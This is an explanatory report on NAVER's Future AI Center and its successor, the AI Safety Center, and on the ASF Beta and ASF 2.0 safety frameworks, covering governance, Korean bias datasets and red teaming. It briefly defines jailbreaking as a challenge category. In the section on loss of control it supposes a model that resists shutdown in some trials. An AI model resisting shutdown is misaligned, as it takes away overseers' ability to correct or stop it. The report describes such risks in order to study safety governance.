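# NAVER Future AI Center: founding, structure and links to HyperCLOVA X

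## Why NAVER created the center in January 2024

NAVER, a South Korean internet company, set up the Future AI Center on 1 January 2024 to research AI safety and work on AI policy. The center reported directly to the chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon. Its head, Ha Jung-woo, also ran AI innovation at NAVER Cloud, the subsidiary that builds the company's language models.

NAVER, founded in 1999, runs South Korea's largest search portal. About 48 million people a day visited its main page in 2023, according to *Integrated Report 2023* (2024), its annual report to investors. NAVER has also built businesses in shopping, payments, online comics and cloud computing. Its revenue was 9.67 trillion won in 2023. In 2024 it passed 10 trillion won (about $7 billion), a first for a Korean internet company, according to Fortune's *Choi Soo-yeon*.

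NAVER Cloud, a NAVER subsidiary, rents out computing power and sells software to businesses and public bodies. In the first half of 2023, NAVER moved its scattered AI and business-software groups, including the Clova AI group and the translation service Papago, into NAVER Cloud. This put the people who built NAVER's AI and the people who sold it to other companies in the same subsidiary. The cloud business was still small, at 4.6% of group revenue in 2023.

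This arrangement produced HyperCLOVA X, a family of large language models, in August 2023. A large language model learns statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to write, answer questions and summarize. NAVER built HyperCLOVA X around Korean. Its predecessor, HyperCLOVA, had 204 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Within a few months, HyperCLOVA X powered a chatbot (CLOVA X) and a search service (Cue:), and from October 2023 other companies could build on it too. A fault in the model could therefore affect many products at once, including some from other companies.

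AI safety research at a company like NAVER mostly means finding and reducing faults in AI models. The post *NAVER's approach to AI safety* (NAVER, 2024) starts with the models themselves, which may state falsehoods, repeat hate speech or absorb bias from their training data. It then discusses people who use a working model for fraud or disinformation, and the possibility that people will hand so much decision-making to very capable systems that they lose control of them. The daily work is more modest. NAVER's research page lists building test datasets, provoking models into harmful output to expose their weak points, studying attacks and defenses, and aligning models with human values during training and use.

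AI policy work includes two different jobs. One is writing the rules that employees follow when they build AI products and deciding who reviews a product and when. The other is dealing with the governments and international bodies that are writing rules for the company. The same people can do both, though in the second job they also speak for their employer's interests.

### What NAVER had before 2024

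NAVER began working on AI ethics in 2018 with Seoul National University's AI Policy Initiative, a research group on AI and public policy. In 2021 the two produced the NAVER AI Ethics Principles, which NAVER requires all its employees to respect. The five principles are to develop AI for people, respect diversity, balance reasonable explanation against convenience, consider safety when designing services, and protect privacy and data. The safety principle covers services but does not mention the underlying model, which became the main object of safety research after 2023.

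Principles this general settle few actual cases, so in 2022 NAVER introduced CHEC (Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethical Considerations). A team planning an AI service brings it to the company's AI policy staff, and together they work out what people outside the company might object to. They check those objections against the principles and the service's likely effect on society. They then look for feasible changes, considering practical constraints and how users might abuse the service, and consult outside experts where needed. The product team makes the changes, and the policy staff follow up and document the case for later teams. In its account of a United Nations event in Geneva in December 2024, NAVER contrasts this process with a one-sided inspection, reasoning that ethics principles become clichés when the people applying them do not know the product.

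CLOVA CareCall, which telephones older people who live alone, shows what was at stake. It chats with them about their health and meals, then sends a report to local welfare officials. In Gangneung, a call picked up signs that something was wrong, and a welfare worker went to the person's house and took them to hospital. By March 2024 the service had reached about 17,000 people. It could do harm by missing a sign or saying something careless to a lonely person. NAVER and the Seoul National University group made CareCall one of two case studies in their 2022 report on AI ethics.

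However, CHEC consulted on services one at a time with the teams that planned them. That process is poorly suited to examining a general-purpose model, which people outside the company will use in ways nobody at NAVER has planned.

Other people in the company did examine the models. In a May 2024 interview for The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Participates in UN AI Advisory Group Report*, Ha recalled that even before HyperCLOVA came out, he and his colleagues had thought of it as a double-edged sword that would be very dangerous if used carelessly. They set up a red team, a group that deliberately attacks a model to find out what harmful or false output it will produce. Choi cited the red team and the 2021 principles when Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, asked her how NAVER approached AI safety. NAVER published the exchange around the time of the AI Seoul Summit in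 May 2024. Between January 2023 and March 2024, NAVER's researchers also published 12 safety papers at leading conferences and in leading journals and posted another 7 as preprints, on subjects ranging from Korean-language tests of social bias to the security of language models.

In November 2023, NAVER took part in the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, the first international meeting of its kind. Representatives of 28 governments attended, along with technology executives and researchers, and much of the discussion was about "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems. In a post that mentions the summit, NAVER says only that it went to show its commitment to AI safety. Its attendance therefore suggests that it wanted to be associated with the other participants, but is weaker evidence that it contributed anything. NAVER also calls HyperCLOVA X a frontier model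 in that post, so it can expect questions about how it controls the risks.

### The reorganization of 1 January 2024

On 3 January, The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon* gave the first account of the center, citing unnamed industry sources. It reported that NAVER had reorganized on 1 January and set up the Future AI Center directly under Choi, with Ha in charge and a team of about 100. The center would research technology to make AI safer, draw up AI ethics policies, and take part in the development and risk management of HyperCLOVA X. It would also pursue safety research with joint research centers, which the newspaper did not name.

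The newspaper's unnamed sources are weak evidence for the center's founding date and mandate, but NAVER later confirmed nearly all of what they said. The fullest confirmation is in NAVER's integrated report, which its board approved in June 2024 and the outside assurance firm DNV checked. The report describes a dedicated organization for AI safety research, new in January 2024 and directly under the chief executive. It lists two roles for the center, which are researching safety and setting and overseeing the company's AI ethics policy. Under those roles, it includes managing the safety of HyperCLOVA X and other AI products, building safety datasets, and releasing source code. The August 2024 post gives the same month and purpose. Neither source gives the exact day, so that detail depends on the newspaper.

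The integrated report also names the research partners as the University of Toronto and the University of Tübingen in Germany. NAVER signed a memorandum with Tübingen on safe and trustworthy AI. These partnerships may or may not be the "joint research centers" in the January story. NAVER already had university centers with other goals. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver and KAIST Establish AI Joint Research Center*, Ha co-headed one with KAIST, a leading Korean science university, where more than 100 researchers aimed to develop AI that helps people turn a good story into multimedia content.

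NAVER also claims that the center was the first of its kind in the Korean IT industry, though whether it was depends a good deal on what counts as a dedicated unit.

The best explanation on record comes from Ha, who told The Asia Business Daily that questions of AI responsibility and safety were coming up around the world and that NAVER had judged it necessary to establish safety governance systematically across the whole company. He presented the center as a continuation of the red team. His account fits NAVER's position at the end of 2023, when it had principles, a consultation process, a red team and published research, all developed at different times for different purposes. A unit under the chief executive could in principle bring them together. The center opened only two months after the Bletchley Park summit, but Ha did not mention the summit as a reason, and the release of HyperCLOVA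 X in August 2023 had given NAVER a reason of its own.

NAVER also had a corporate-reporting reason, which is better documented. It included strengthening AI safety in Choi's personal targets for 2024, as one of the environmental, social and governance goals that the board sets for executives each year. In 2023, scores on such goals affected the chief executive's incentive pay, so Choi had a direct interest in showing progress. The target is weak evidence that AI safety was a high priority, though. When NAVER ranked 20 sustainability topics by importance for the same report, the one that includes AI ethics came sixth, just below the five that it treated as material.

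### How far it was a safety unit

Accounts of the center's purpose differ slightly. In its August 2024 post, NAVER calls the center "dedicated to AI safety research", and the research page uses almost the same words. The Asia Business Daily described it as responsible for both AI safety and advancing AI technology. *Jung-Woo Ha*, a speaker biography from the semiconductor trade show SEMICON Korea, does not mention safety and describes Ha as responsible for "long-term AI research and global AI ecosystem strategy".

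The biography is the easiest of these to discount. It lists both of Ha's posts and then describes his responsibilities in one phrase, which could easily refer mainly to his job at NAVER Cloud, and a semiconductor audience would care more about strategy than about red teams. The newspaper's description is harder to discount because it is the earliest, and nobody had yet polished it for investors or for an audience interested in safety. NAVER's later descriptions still mention managing the safety of HyperCLOVA X but not developing it. The published record does not show whether the newspaper's sources confused the center with the model-building team that Ha also led, or whether the center had both jobs at the start and NAVER later found the narrower description more useful.

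NAVER's leaders also linked AI safety to cultural diversity and sovereign AI, which complicates the matter further. In May 2024 the company's founder, Lee Haejin, argued that diverse models that respect different cultures are fundamental to AI safety, and NAVER (2024) put this position in the headline material of its announcement. A month later NAVER (2024) presented its new AI Safety Framework, a set of procedures for assessing model risks, as a way to build a secure "sovereign AI" ecosystem. Sovereign AI means AI that a country builds with its own data, infrastructure and people, to suit its own language and culture. NAVER sells sovereign AI, and Ha described it as a business model in an interview for MLex's *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says* (2024). He also urged the government to pass narrower laws promoting the AI industry rather than focus on an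 all-encompassing AI law.

Part of this argument is sound. Ha pointed out in the May interview that age, region and feminism are the explosive subjects in South Korea, while in the United States race is. A model that passes American bias tests may still offend or mislead Korean users, so someone has to build Korean tests. That is safety work, and a company with a Korean model is well placed to do it. But the argument supports testing every model against local standards, whoever made it, and does not show that the world gets safer each time another company trains its own large model. On Lee's definition, NAVER's commercial expansion would count as a safety measure almost automatically, and a unit working under that definition can spend all its time on ecosystem strategy and still sincerely describe itself as dedicated to safety.

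The center's policy mandate was also narrower than it sounds, because its work on AI policy overlapped with the role of another executive, Yoo Bong-seok. In the month the center opened, NAVER put him in charge of government affairs, legal affairs, public relations and personal information, according to Daum News' *Naver implements first 2024 organizational changes* (2024). He was to oversee company policy and risk management as a whole.

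My reading of the labels would matter less if there were something to measure, and there is a little.

NAVER's AI safety targets for 2024 were to publish at least ten research papers and to adopt and publish the AI Safety Framework. The first target required little change, since NAVER was already publishing about ten papers a year at leading venues (12 in the 15 months to March 2024), and the center did not exist for most of that period. But NAVER had no company-wide procedure for deciding when a model was too risky to release, and writing one is the sort of governance task that Ha gave as the reason for creating the center.

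## Reporting line, leadership and staff, from 2024 to 2026

The Future AI Center was part of the parent company, while the HyperCLOVA X developers worked at NAVER Cloud. Ha Jung-woo was the main link between the two groups because he held a post at each company.

In the same reorganization, Choi also took direct charge of NAVER's news services, previously under Yoo Bong-seok, so the center's direct reporting line was not unique. According to Daum News, observers linked the news move to disputes over the fairness of NAVER's algorithms and over copyright in AI training, ahead of a general election. Nobody gave the same explanation for the Future AI Center, but mistakes over either news or AI could have caused NAVER political trouble, and a chief executive would have good reason to want early warning.

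### Ha's two jobs

Ha joined NAVER Labs, the group's robotics and AI research company, in 2015. He led Clova AI Research for three years from 2017 and became head of the AI Lab in October 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily. Bizhankook, a Korean news site, also credits him with overseeing HyperCLOVA X.

Ha's two posts probably made safety work easier in some ways. Researchers testing a model before its release need unfinished versions of it, computing time, and developers who will explain what they have changed. A unit in the parent company would normally have to ask the subsidiary for all of this, whereas Ha could arrange much of it himself. He could also press for fixes without first persuading another executive that the faults mattered. NAVER presented this closeness as a strength in its December 2024 release about the Geneva event, where it quoted Ha, as head of the center, crediting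 its safety policies to "close collaboration with service planning and development teams".

The safety center lost independence because the same person led both it and AI innovation at the subsidiary. Suppose that a week before a launch, a safety researcher finds that the new model gives dangerous medical advice. The head of a safety center should want to delay the launch until someone has fixed the model, but the head of AI innovation has customers waiting. If two people hold those jobs, they argue, and the argument may reach the chief executive. If one person holds both, he can decide alone, and nobody above him has to hear about the conflict.

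That is an inference from his job titles. Nobody has reported that Ha overrode a safety objection, and NAVER does not appear to have discussed the conflict publicly. *초거대AI가 불러온 대변화와 우리의 대응전략* (Ha, 2024), a lecture on how South Korea should respond to very large AI models, offers some evidence of how he ranked the risks. He put both his titles on the first slide. On a later slide, he sorted the dangers of generative AI into technical limits, deliberate misuse and loss of control, then added that the greatest threat was a lack of AI competitiveness. On the next slide, he urged his audience to think about the truth behind foreign AI regulation, ending with "please!" He also promoted NAVER's HyperCLOVA X products in the lecture.

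Ha was lecturing on national strategy, not deciding whether to release a product, and a country with no AI industry may also find it harder to test the models it imports. But he had been running NAVER's safety unit for four months, and he ranked falling behind above every danger he listed. A safety researcher with bad news about a product would have had reason to wonder how he would take it.

### The figure of about 100 people

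The only published staff figure comes from the first report of the center's creation, in The Asia Business Daily. It describes Ha as the head of NAVER Cloud's AI Innovation Center "who oversees AI strategy with a team of about 100 members". The team could be the new center, the group Ha already ran at NAVER Cloud, or everyone who answered to him in both companies. His wider organization is slightly more likely from the wording, because the clause describes Ha and his work on strategy, while the center's own duties come later in the article.

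The English text may well be a translation, in which case the Korean original could settle the question, but no Korean report with the figure has been found. The Maeil Business Newspaper's article on the same reorganization, carried by Daum News, gives no number, and NAVER does not appear to have published one.

The parent company had 4,417 employees at the end of 2023, according to NAVER, so a center of 100 would have been a serious commitment, at more than 2% of its workforce. If the 100 were mostly Ha's existing staff at NAVER Cloud, the new center may have been a handful of researchers and policy specialists. Even if all 100 worked at the center, they would not all have been safety researchers, since it also worked on policy. The number of people who worked on safety full time in 2024 remains unknown, and 100 is not a reliable estimate.

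### The AI Safety Lab and the policy lawyers

One of the few other people named in the record is Lee Hwa-ran, who led the "Naver AI Safety Lab" in November 2024. That month, The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Meets 'AI Four Kings' Bengio... Strengthening Cooperation for 'Safe AI'* reported that she and Ha had met Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and prominent voice on the dangers of AI. Bengio had asked for the meeting because he wanted to see how NAVER applied safety procedures in actual development, outside a university.

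Her lab was probably part of the Future AI Center. The center was NAVER's unit for safety research, its head, Ha, went to the meeting with her, and the newspaper listed the lab under Naver but Ha's post under Naver Cloud. However, the article gives only Ha's NAVER Cloud title and does not mention the center, so the lab could have belonged to NAVER Cloud instead. Ha also said in his lecture that NAVER had a dedicated safety team before AI safety became a worldwide concern, and the lab may have been that team under a newer name. No available source places the lab inside the center, so showing it there on an organization chart would be a guess.

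The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shares AI Safety Policy Cases at the UN* identifies Park Woo-cheol as a lawyer in Policy/RM, the policy and risk management division that Yoo had run since January 2024. Park presented CHEC at the Geneva event in December, while NAVER's release about the event quoted Ha, from the center. At least some of the expertise on AI policy was therefore outside the center, in the division run by Yoo, who would later take over AI safety as well.

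### How a risk reached the board in 2024

The AI Safety Framework of June 2024 (ASF Beta) gave the center a formal role in decisions about risk. The version NAVER posted that August sets out three steps (NAVER, 2024). They would apply, for example, if a tester found that a new version of HyperCLOVA X gave useful help with making biochemical weapons, which is the framework's own example of a dangerous use.

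The Future AI Center first brings together the relevant teams to discuss the problem at working level. NAVER does not list these teams, but here they would presumably include the developers, testers and company lawyers. They would rate the danger with the framework's risk tests and look for a fix. The risk management working group then decides whether to raise the matter with the board. If it does, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision.

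The framework sets no criteria or deadline for the working group's choice in the second step. It also does not specify what happens to a risk that the group decides not to raise, or whether the center can appeal. Presumably the risk goes back to the teams that were discussing it, which would include the people who want to release the model. A serious concern could therefore never reach the board.

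The written route gave Choi no step of her own, but she sat on the board and the center reported to her, so Ha could tell her about a problem whatever the working group thought. This informal route may have mattered more than the written one, but it depended entirely on Ha, who held two jobs, choosing to use it.

NAVER did not say in the framework who ran the working group. It was probably under Yoo from the start, since he already oversaw risk management and the group was under him by 2026. If so, the 2024 system had a useful but accidental feature, because one executive raised concerns and another, with different interests, decided whether they went further. NAVER does not appear to have published a case that reached the board, so it is hard to know whether the system worked as written.

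### After Ha left

On 15 June 2025 South Korea's presidential office appointed Ha as its senior secretary for AI. Bizhankook described him as the former head of NAVER Cloud's AI Innovation Center, and The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration* also identified him by his NAVER Cloud post. NAVER still called him head of the Future AI Center in December 2024. He probably kept that job until he left, but the six months in between are undocumented.

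There is no public record of a successor. Yun Sang-doo, who led AI research at NAVER Cloud, spoke for the group at a Seoul forum on AI safety in 2025, but he used his NAVER Cloud title, and the speech is not evidence that he took over the center.

NAVER's *Integrated Report 2025* (2026), which the board approved in June 2026, still describes the center as a unit directly under the Chief Data and Content Officer and places the AI Lab, which Ha used to run, within it. NAVER does not name a head of the center. There is also no known statement that NAVER closed the center, renamed it or merged it into another unit.

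The new boss is Kim Kwang-hyun, a computer scientist who joined NAVER's search team in 2000 and rose to run its search and data business. He became Chief Data and Content Officer on 1 February 2026, so the center cannot have come under that office before then. According to The Asia Business Daily's *NAVER Appoints Three New C-Level Leaders to "Enhance AI Competitiveness"*, his job is to speed up the use of AI agents in NAVER's main services and to bring its search and data technology together. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for its user, such as finding and buying a product.

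The description of the center's work had also changed. NAVER's report covers the center in a chapter on digital inclusion, where the AI Lab's projects include a tablet app for autistic children who speak little or not at all. The app suggests word cards to the child and gives the parent ways to keep the conversation going, and it won a best paper award at a leading conference in 2025. This research differs from the safety governance that Ha gave as the reason for creating the center. The center may still do some safety research, since a chapter on inclusion would naturally feature inclusion projects. NAVER says that three of its ten papers accepted at another major conference that year were about the control and safety of generative AI, but it doesn't say which unit wrote them.

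### The AI Safety Center of 2026

Yoo took over responsibility for AI safety. He became Chief Responsibility Officer on the same day Kim took up his new post, in a reshuffle that increased NAVER's top executive posts from three to six. Yoo was a journalist for more than a decade before he joined NAVER in 2007 to run its news editing team, and he later oversaw its service operations. His new job, much like his old one, covered company policy and risk management.

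NAVER (2026) reports that it established the AI Safety Center within his organization in March 2026. The center is separate from the Future AI Center. It sets safety policy for NAVER and its subsidiaries, develops methods for testing models and services, and helps product teams follow the rules. Some of this work is compliance with South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The center works out which services must disclose to users that they contain generative AI and advises product teams on how to do it.

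No available source names the center's head. The most visible person in the new arrangement is Song Dae-seop, NAVER's AI Safety Policy Leader. Lee (2026) reported in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* that Song presented the second version of the safety framework (ASF 2.0) in Seoul on 8 July. His title suggests that he leads the policy side, but not necessarily the whole unit.

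NAVER has given different dates for the center's creation. In ASF 2.0, the company says it established the center in March 2026. In the integrated report, it says it "expanded and reorganized" the center that month, and it lists the center's creation among its achievements for 2025. Both can be true if a smaller unit with the same name existed in 2025 and moved to Yoo's organization the following spring. That unit would have started elsewhere in the company, possibly in Yoo's old division or Lee Hwa-ran's lab, because the office of Chief Responsibility Officer did not exist until February 2026. The record does not show where it started, and knowing this would explain much of what happened to the Future AI Center's safety work.

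The cover of the 2024 framework now on NAVER's site wrongly implies that the AI Safety Center existed in June 2024 and was in charge of the first framework. It gives 17 June 2024 as the initial publication date and, just below, "Managed by: NAVER AI Safety Center" (NAVER, 2024). The Korean copy has the same two lines (NAVER, 2024). However, the governance section of the same document still gives the first step to the Future AI Center, and the version that NAVER posted in August 2024 has no "Managed by" line. NAVER almost certainly added that line when the new unit took over the document.

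### What changed between the two structures

ASF 2.0 divides the work into three layers. The teams that build models and run services carry out the framework. Yoo's organization, with the AI Safety Center and the risk management working group, manages and supports them. The board oversees the system and makes the final decisions.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit responsible for safety | Future AI Center | AI Safety Center |
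| Reports to | Chief executive | Chief Responsibility Officer |
| Link to model development | Its head also ran AI innovation at NAVER Cloud | No shared head on record |
| Risk management working group | Decides what to raise with the board | In the same layer as the safety unit, role not specified |
| Claim to independence | None | NAVER says that the unit "maintains its independence" |
| Final decision | Board or its risk management committee | Board, through its risk management committee |

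On paper, the safety unit has moved down a level, since Yoo now stands between it and the chief executive. But it did not lose an independent line to Choi, because the old one ran through Ha, who was also responsible for the product. Yoo does not build models and has no launch of his own to protect, so the new structure is better on the specific conflict that Ha's two jobs created.

This arrangement has a different weakness, because the safety unit and the working group are now both in Yoo's part of the company. If the group still decides what to raise with the board, one executive is responsible both for finding problems and for reporting them. Yoo's duties since 2024 had also included public relations. An executive with that job has good reason to stop a product that would embarrass the company, but nearly as much reason to keep an embarrassing finding quiet.

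NAVER's claim of independence does little to resolve this, because the company does not mention any power for the AI Safety Center to block a release, any right to approach the board without going through Yoo, or any protection for its head. NAVER says it seeks advice from independent outside experts on safety evaluations and important decisions. That could help, depending on who the experts are and whether their advice is binding.

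The board made the final decisions under both arrangements, and formal independence is strongest at this level. As of March 2026 the risk management committee had three members, all independent directors: Byun Jae-sang, who chairs it and used to run an insurance company; Noh Hyuk-joon, a law professor at Seoul National University; and Samuel Rhee, an investment manager. The biographies that NAVER published in 2024 show no background in AI for any of the three, so on technical questions they would depend heavily on what Yoo's staff chose to tell them.

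## How the center's work reached HyperCLOVA X

Much of the safety work behind HyperCLOVA X predates the Future AI Center. By January 2024, NAVER's researchers had presented Korean data on sensitive subjects, and its red team was already attacking the models. The biggest addition of the center's first year was ASF Beta, a set of written rules for deciding when a model was too risky to release. NAVER has since written a second version that deals mostly with services and omits one of the two original tests.

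### The Korean datasets

NAVER applies three datasets from its own research to HyperCLOVA X. SQuARe (Sensitive Questions and Acceptable Responses) collects questions on sensitive subjects, with examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers. KoSBi covers prejudice against social groups. KoBBQ (Korean Bias Benchmark for Question Answering) tests whether prejudice affects a model's answers.

An invented example shows how a test like KoBBQ works. Money goes missing from a house with two lodgers, one from Seoul and one from a rural province, and the model must answer who took it. The passage contains no evidence against either lodger, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that repeatedly chooses the lodger from the provinces has probably picked up a stereotype from its training text. A test translated from American English could easily miss this stereotype.

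At least one of the datasets predates the center. In its June 2024 release on the framework, NAVER said it had presented "a vast new Korean dataset" on issues such as religion and ethics at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading language technology conference. The description fits SQuARe best. The study also included suggestions for redesigning such data for other languages, because societies differ in what they find sensitive. NAVER listed all three datasets as in use by August 2024, which would have left the center little time to build any of them from scratch.

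The meaning of "apply" is less clear. NAVER could have trained the model on the datasets, used them to build a filter that blocks bad answers, or set them aside to test the model. In the June release, NAVER refers to its Korean safety data as training datasets, while its framework links SQuARe and KoSBi to a public collection of benchmarks, which are standard tests. Both uses are legitimate, but they require different questions, because a model trained on the test questions will do well on them whether or not it has become less biased. NAVER does not explain how it kept the training and test questions separate.

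The HyperCLOVA X Technical Report of April 2024 ranked HyperCLOVA X highest for harmlessness among the models chosen for comparison, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*. The report was NAVER's own, and a ranking depends heavily on which models are included. The center can take little credit for the result, because NAVER had released HyperCLOVA X in August 2023 and the center was less than four months old when the report came out.

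### Red teaming and the April 2024 challenge

A red team looks for problems that test datasets don't cover. According to NAVER, its red team regularly tests HyperCLOVA X in 14 areas, including hate speech, violence, biased information, factual errors and copyright infringement. The team also works on safety filters and data cleaning, so it can act on at least some of what it finds.

NAVER lists this work right after introducing the center, which suggests that red teaming had become part of the center's job by August 2024, though the center inherited the team.

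In April 2024 NAVER opened this kind of testing to other people. NAVER reports that it held its first Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge that month, in which participants attacked large language models in seven areas:

- human rights violations
- disinformation
- inconsistency
- cyberattacks
- bias and discrimination
- illegal content
- jailbreaking

Jailbreaking, the last item on the list, is more a method than a harm. It means wording a request so that the model ignores its restrictions, and the user can then ask for almost anything else on the list.

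The participants got models to give biased or discriminatory answers, but NAVER does not give a success rate or connect any of the findings to a later change in HyperCLOVA X. A challenge like this is useful to a developer mainly if the successful attacks become training data or permanent tests, and it is unclear whether that happened.

The datasets and the red team mostly dealt with everyday failings such as prejudice, insults and false statements. NAVER calls these technological limitations and mentions them in ASF Beta, but includes no test for them. ASF Beta's two tests cover the other risks on NAVER's list, loss of control and misuse. So the safety work that most clearly reached the model largely dealt with different risks from those covered by the rules for releasing it.

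### ASF Beta's test for loss of control

ASF Beta was the first framework of its kind in South Korea, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI*.

In the framework, loss of control means AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". NAVER uses its risk assessment scale to examine whether this risk grows as AI systems become more capable. It first sorts systems into three levels. Frontier AI has the highest capabilities that exist now or will exist within a few years, and NAVER aims to assess it every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. Future AI does not exist yet, so it doesn't need a schedule yet. The third level, "hyperscale" AI, has no assessment schedule.

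HyperCLOVA X could belong to either of two levels in NAVER's safety framework. The framework requires a quarterly assessment for frontier models but none for hyperscale ones. In August 2024, twelve days after posting the framework on its technology site, NAVER used both labels for HyperCLOVA X in the same sentence. It probably meant the frontier level, since it was presenting the model as part of the international debate on frontier AI, but a safety rule should not depend on guessing which label applies.

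Performance is hard to reduce to one number, so NAVER suggests estimating it from the amount of computing used in training. Suppose NAVER assesses a model on 1 March and the next assessment is due on 1 June. In April the developers finish a successor with twice as many parameters, trained on four times as much text. Training compute grows roughly with the product of parameters and text, so the successor has used about eight times as much. That is over the limit, so NAVER assesses it immediately. If the developers had trained the successor on only twice as much text, the factor would have been about four and the assessment could have waited until June.

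Suppose also that the assessors find that the new model resists shutdown in three trials out of a hundred, compared with one in a hundred for the old model. The risk has grown along with the capability, which is what the test is meant to detect. But NAVER names no result that would stop development or block a release, so people at each step on the way to the board would have to decide for themselves how much resistance was too much. NAVER also doesn't list what the assessors should measure, so the shutdown trials in this example are a guess.

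The sixfold trigger can't always be applied to exam scores, because a model that already answers half the questions correctly cannot improve sixfold. Compute is easier to measure, but a model can gain new abilities with very little extra training, through better data or tools that let it act on the web. NAVER also doesn't specify whether the baseline is the last model assessed or the last one released. The three-month cycle is the better part of the design because it requires a new assessment even if nobody has noticed a jump in ability.

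### ASF Beta's test for misuse

For the misuse test, NAVER asks whether a system has a general or a special purpose, and whether its need for safeguards is low or high. The answers lead to one of four decisions.

| Purpose | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General | Release, then monitor | Withhold until further safeguards are in place |
| Special | Release only to authorized users | Do not release |

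A hypothetical chemistry assistant could fall into any of the four cells. If it is part of a public chatbot and only explains school chemistry, NAVER releases it and continues to monitor it. If testers find that the chatbot also gives useful help with nerve agents, NAVER releases it only after added filters or retraining have proved effective. If a version made for drug companies has little potential for harm, NAVER releases it only to approved researchers. If that version would be dangerous even when they use it, NAVER does not release it.

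Unlike the loss-of-control test, this one can clearly rule out deployment, but NAVER's own accounts differ on how final that decision is. Under the framework, a special-purpose system with a high need for safeguards "should not be deployed". In the June release, NAVER says it withholds any system that needs extensive safeguards, whatever its purpose, only until it has reduced the risk.

The table's cell for authorized users is also odd. NAVER's example in the release is a system for developing biochemical materials, which it would open only to qualified people, yet the table puts this system in the column for a low need for safeguards. This makes sense only if the access restriction is itself the safeguard, so that "low" means something like "low, once we have restricted access". Under the framework, teams from across the company estimate the probability of harm, but the framework does not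 set a threshold between low and high, so whoever chooses the column largely makes the decision.

### ASF 2.0 and the move to services

NAVER published ASF 2.0 in July 2026. The company had been adding AI to its existing services, such as search and shopping, and a single service now often combined several models, some from other companies. South Korea also had a new AI law. NAVER argues that checking one model at a time is no longer enough, because the same model can pose different risks in different services.

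That argument is correct but incomplete. A false answer about a typhoon could put someone in danger, which is worse than the return fee a user might pay after a false answer about a coat. The scope changed a little less than it seems, since the Korean copy of ASF Beta on NAVER's site already defines AI systems as both models and services. But the quarterly test applied to language models, and ASF Beta offered little guidance to a team building a shopping service on a model somebody else had already approved.

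ASF 2.0 starts with a grid of nine risk categories. NAVER names three groups to protect (users, other members of society, and the "AI service ecosystem") and three things to protect for each: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. For example, a shopping agent harms a user's economic value if it buys the wrong product, and the ecosystem's if it unfairly steers customers away from small sellers, assuming the ecosystem includes sellers.

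At least one of the nine, the physical safety of an ecosystem, seems to come from filling in the grid rather than from anyone's experience with a service. It is unclear what the phrase would mean, and NAVER mentions only users and the public when it explains its commitment to protect life.

NAVER next uses an impact matrix to determine how much work a service needs. NAVER first separates special domains, where the law treats AI as high-impact, from general ones.

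- A special-domain service with a high impact gets an impact assessment before launch and further safety evaluations afterwards.
- A special-domain service with a low impact needs suitable safety measures before launch.
- A general service with a broad scope needs the same.
- A general service with a narrow scope also needs basic measures, but NAVER relies more on fixing problems after launch.

The fourth group, services with a narrow scope but a high impact, is the main concern, and NAVER's matrix has no cell for it. A companion chatbot for a few thousand lonely teenagers, for example, could do serious harm. In its explanation, NAVER reserves the lightest treatment for narrow services with a low impact, which would exclude the chatbot.

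More importantly, none of these outcomes blocks a launch. In the 2024 matrix, two of the four cells held a system back, one of them apparently permanently. In 2026, even the highest category assumes a launch, with more checks. NAVER does separately evaluate whether a service meets its safety standards, and a service that failed would presumably have to wait. But ASF 2.0 does not publish those standards or commit NAVER to stopping a service that fails them, so it is weaker than ASF Beta on the most important decision, whether to launch.

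### CHEC 2.0 and the first results

NAVER uses CHEC 2.0 to get product teams to apply this work. The 2022 version was a consultation about ethics, and the new one also covers the safety of models and services and what to tell users about AI-generated content. It runs from the first plans for a service to evaluation after launch. NAVER also uses the process to track where it uses AI across the company. CHEC 2.0 carries out the plan in ASF Beta to build the framework into CHEC.

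The first big case was AI Tab, a conversational search service that can also make bookings or help users buy products. NAVER launched it in June 2026, and it had passed 10 million users by mid-July. Lee reported that NAVER reviewed AI Tab under CHEC 2.0 from design to launch. NAVER launched AI Tab before publishing ASF 2.0, so the team must have worked with an internal version of the rules.

In September NAVER published an *AI Safety Progress Report* on how it had applied ASF 2.0 to real services (정, *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개*, 2026). Its headline figures were 110 separate risks and about 10,000 test items (Edaily, *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증*, 2026). A list of 110 risks is far more useful to a tester than nine broad categories, and suggests the AI Safety Center had done a lot of detailed work in six months.

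The 10,000 test items give limited assurance about any one risk. Spread evenly, they come to about 90 for each risk. If a service passed all 90, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. That rate may be acceptable for clumsy product advice, but not for answers to questions about suicide on a service with 10 million users. NAVER may well have assigned more items to the more serious risks, but the totals don't show whether it did, or how many items the services failed.

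### Outside checks

NAVER has started to bring in outsiders to review its AI work. On 3 November 2026 it announced that AI Tab had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. According to *네이버 'AI탭', 경영시스템 국제표준 ISO·IEC 42001 획득* (박, 2026), this was the first such certification of a Korean company for a search-based AI agent service with a large user base. An independent body, apparently the certification company LRQA, examined NAVER as both the producer of the AI model and the provider of the service, and singled out CHEC 2.0 as a best practice.

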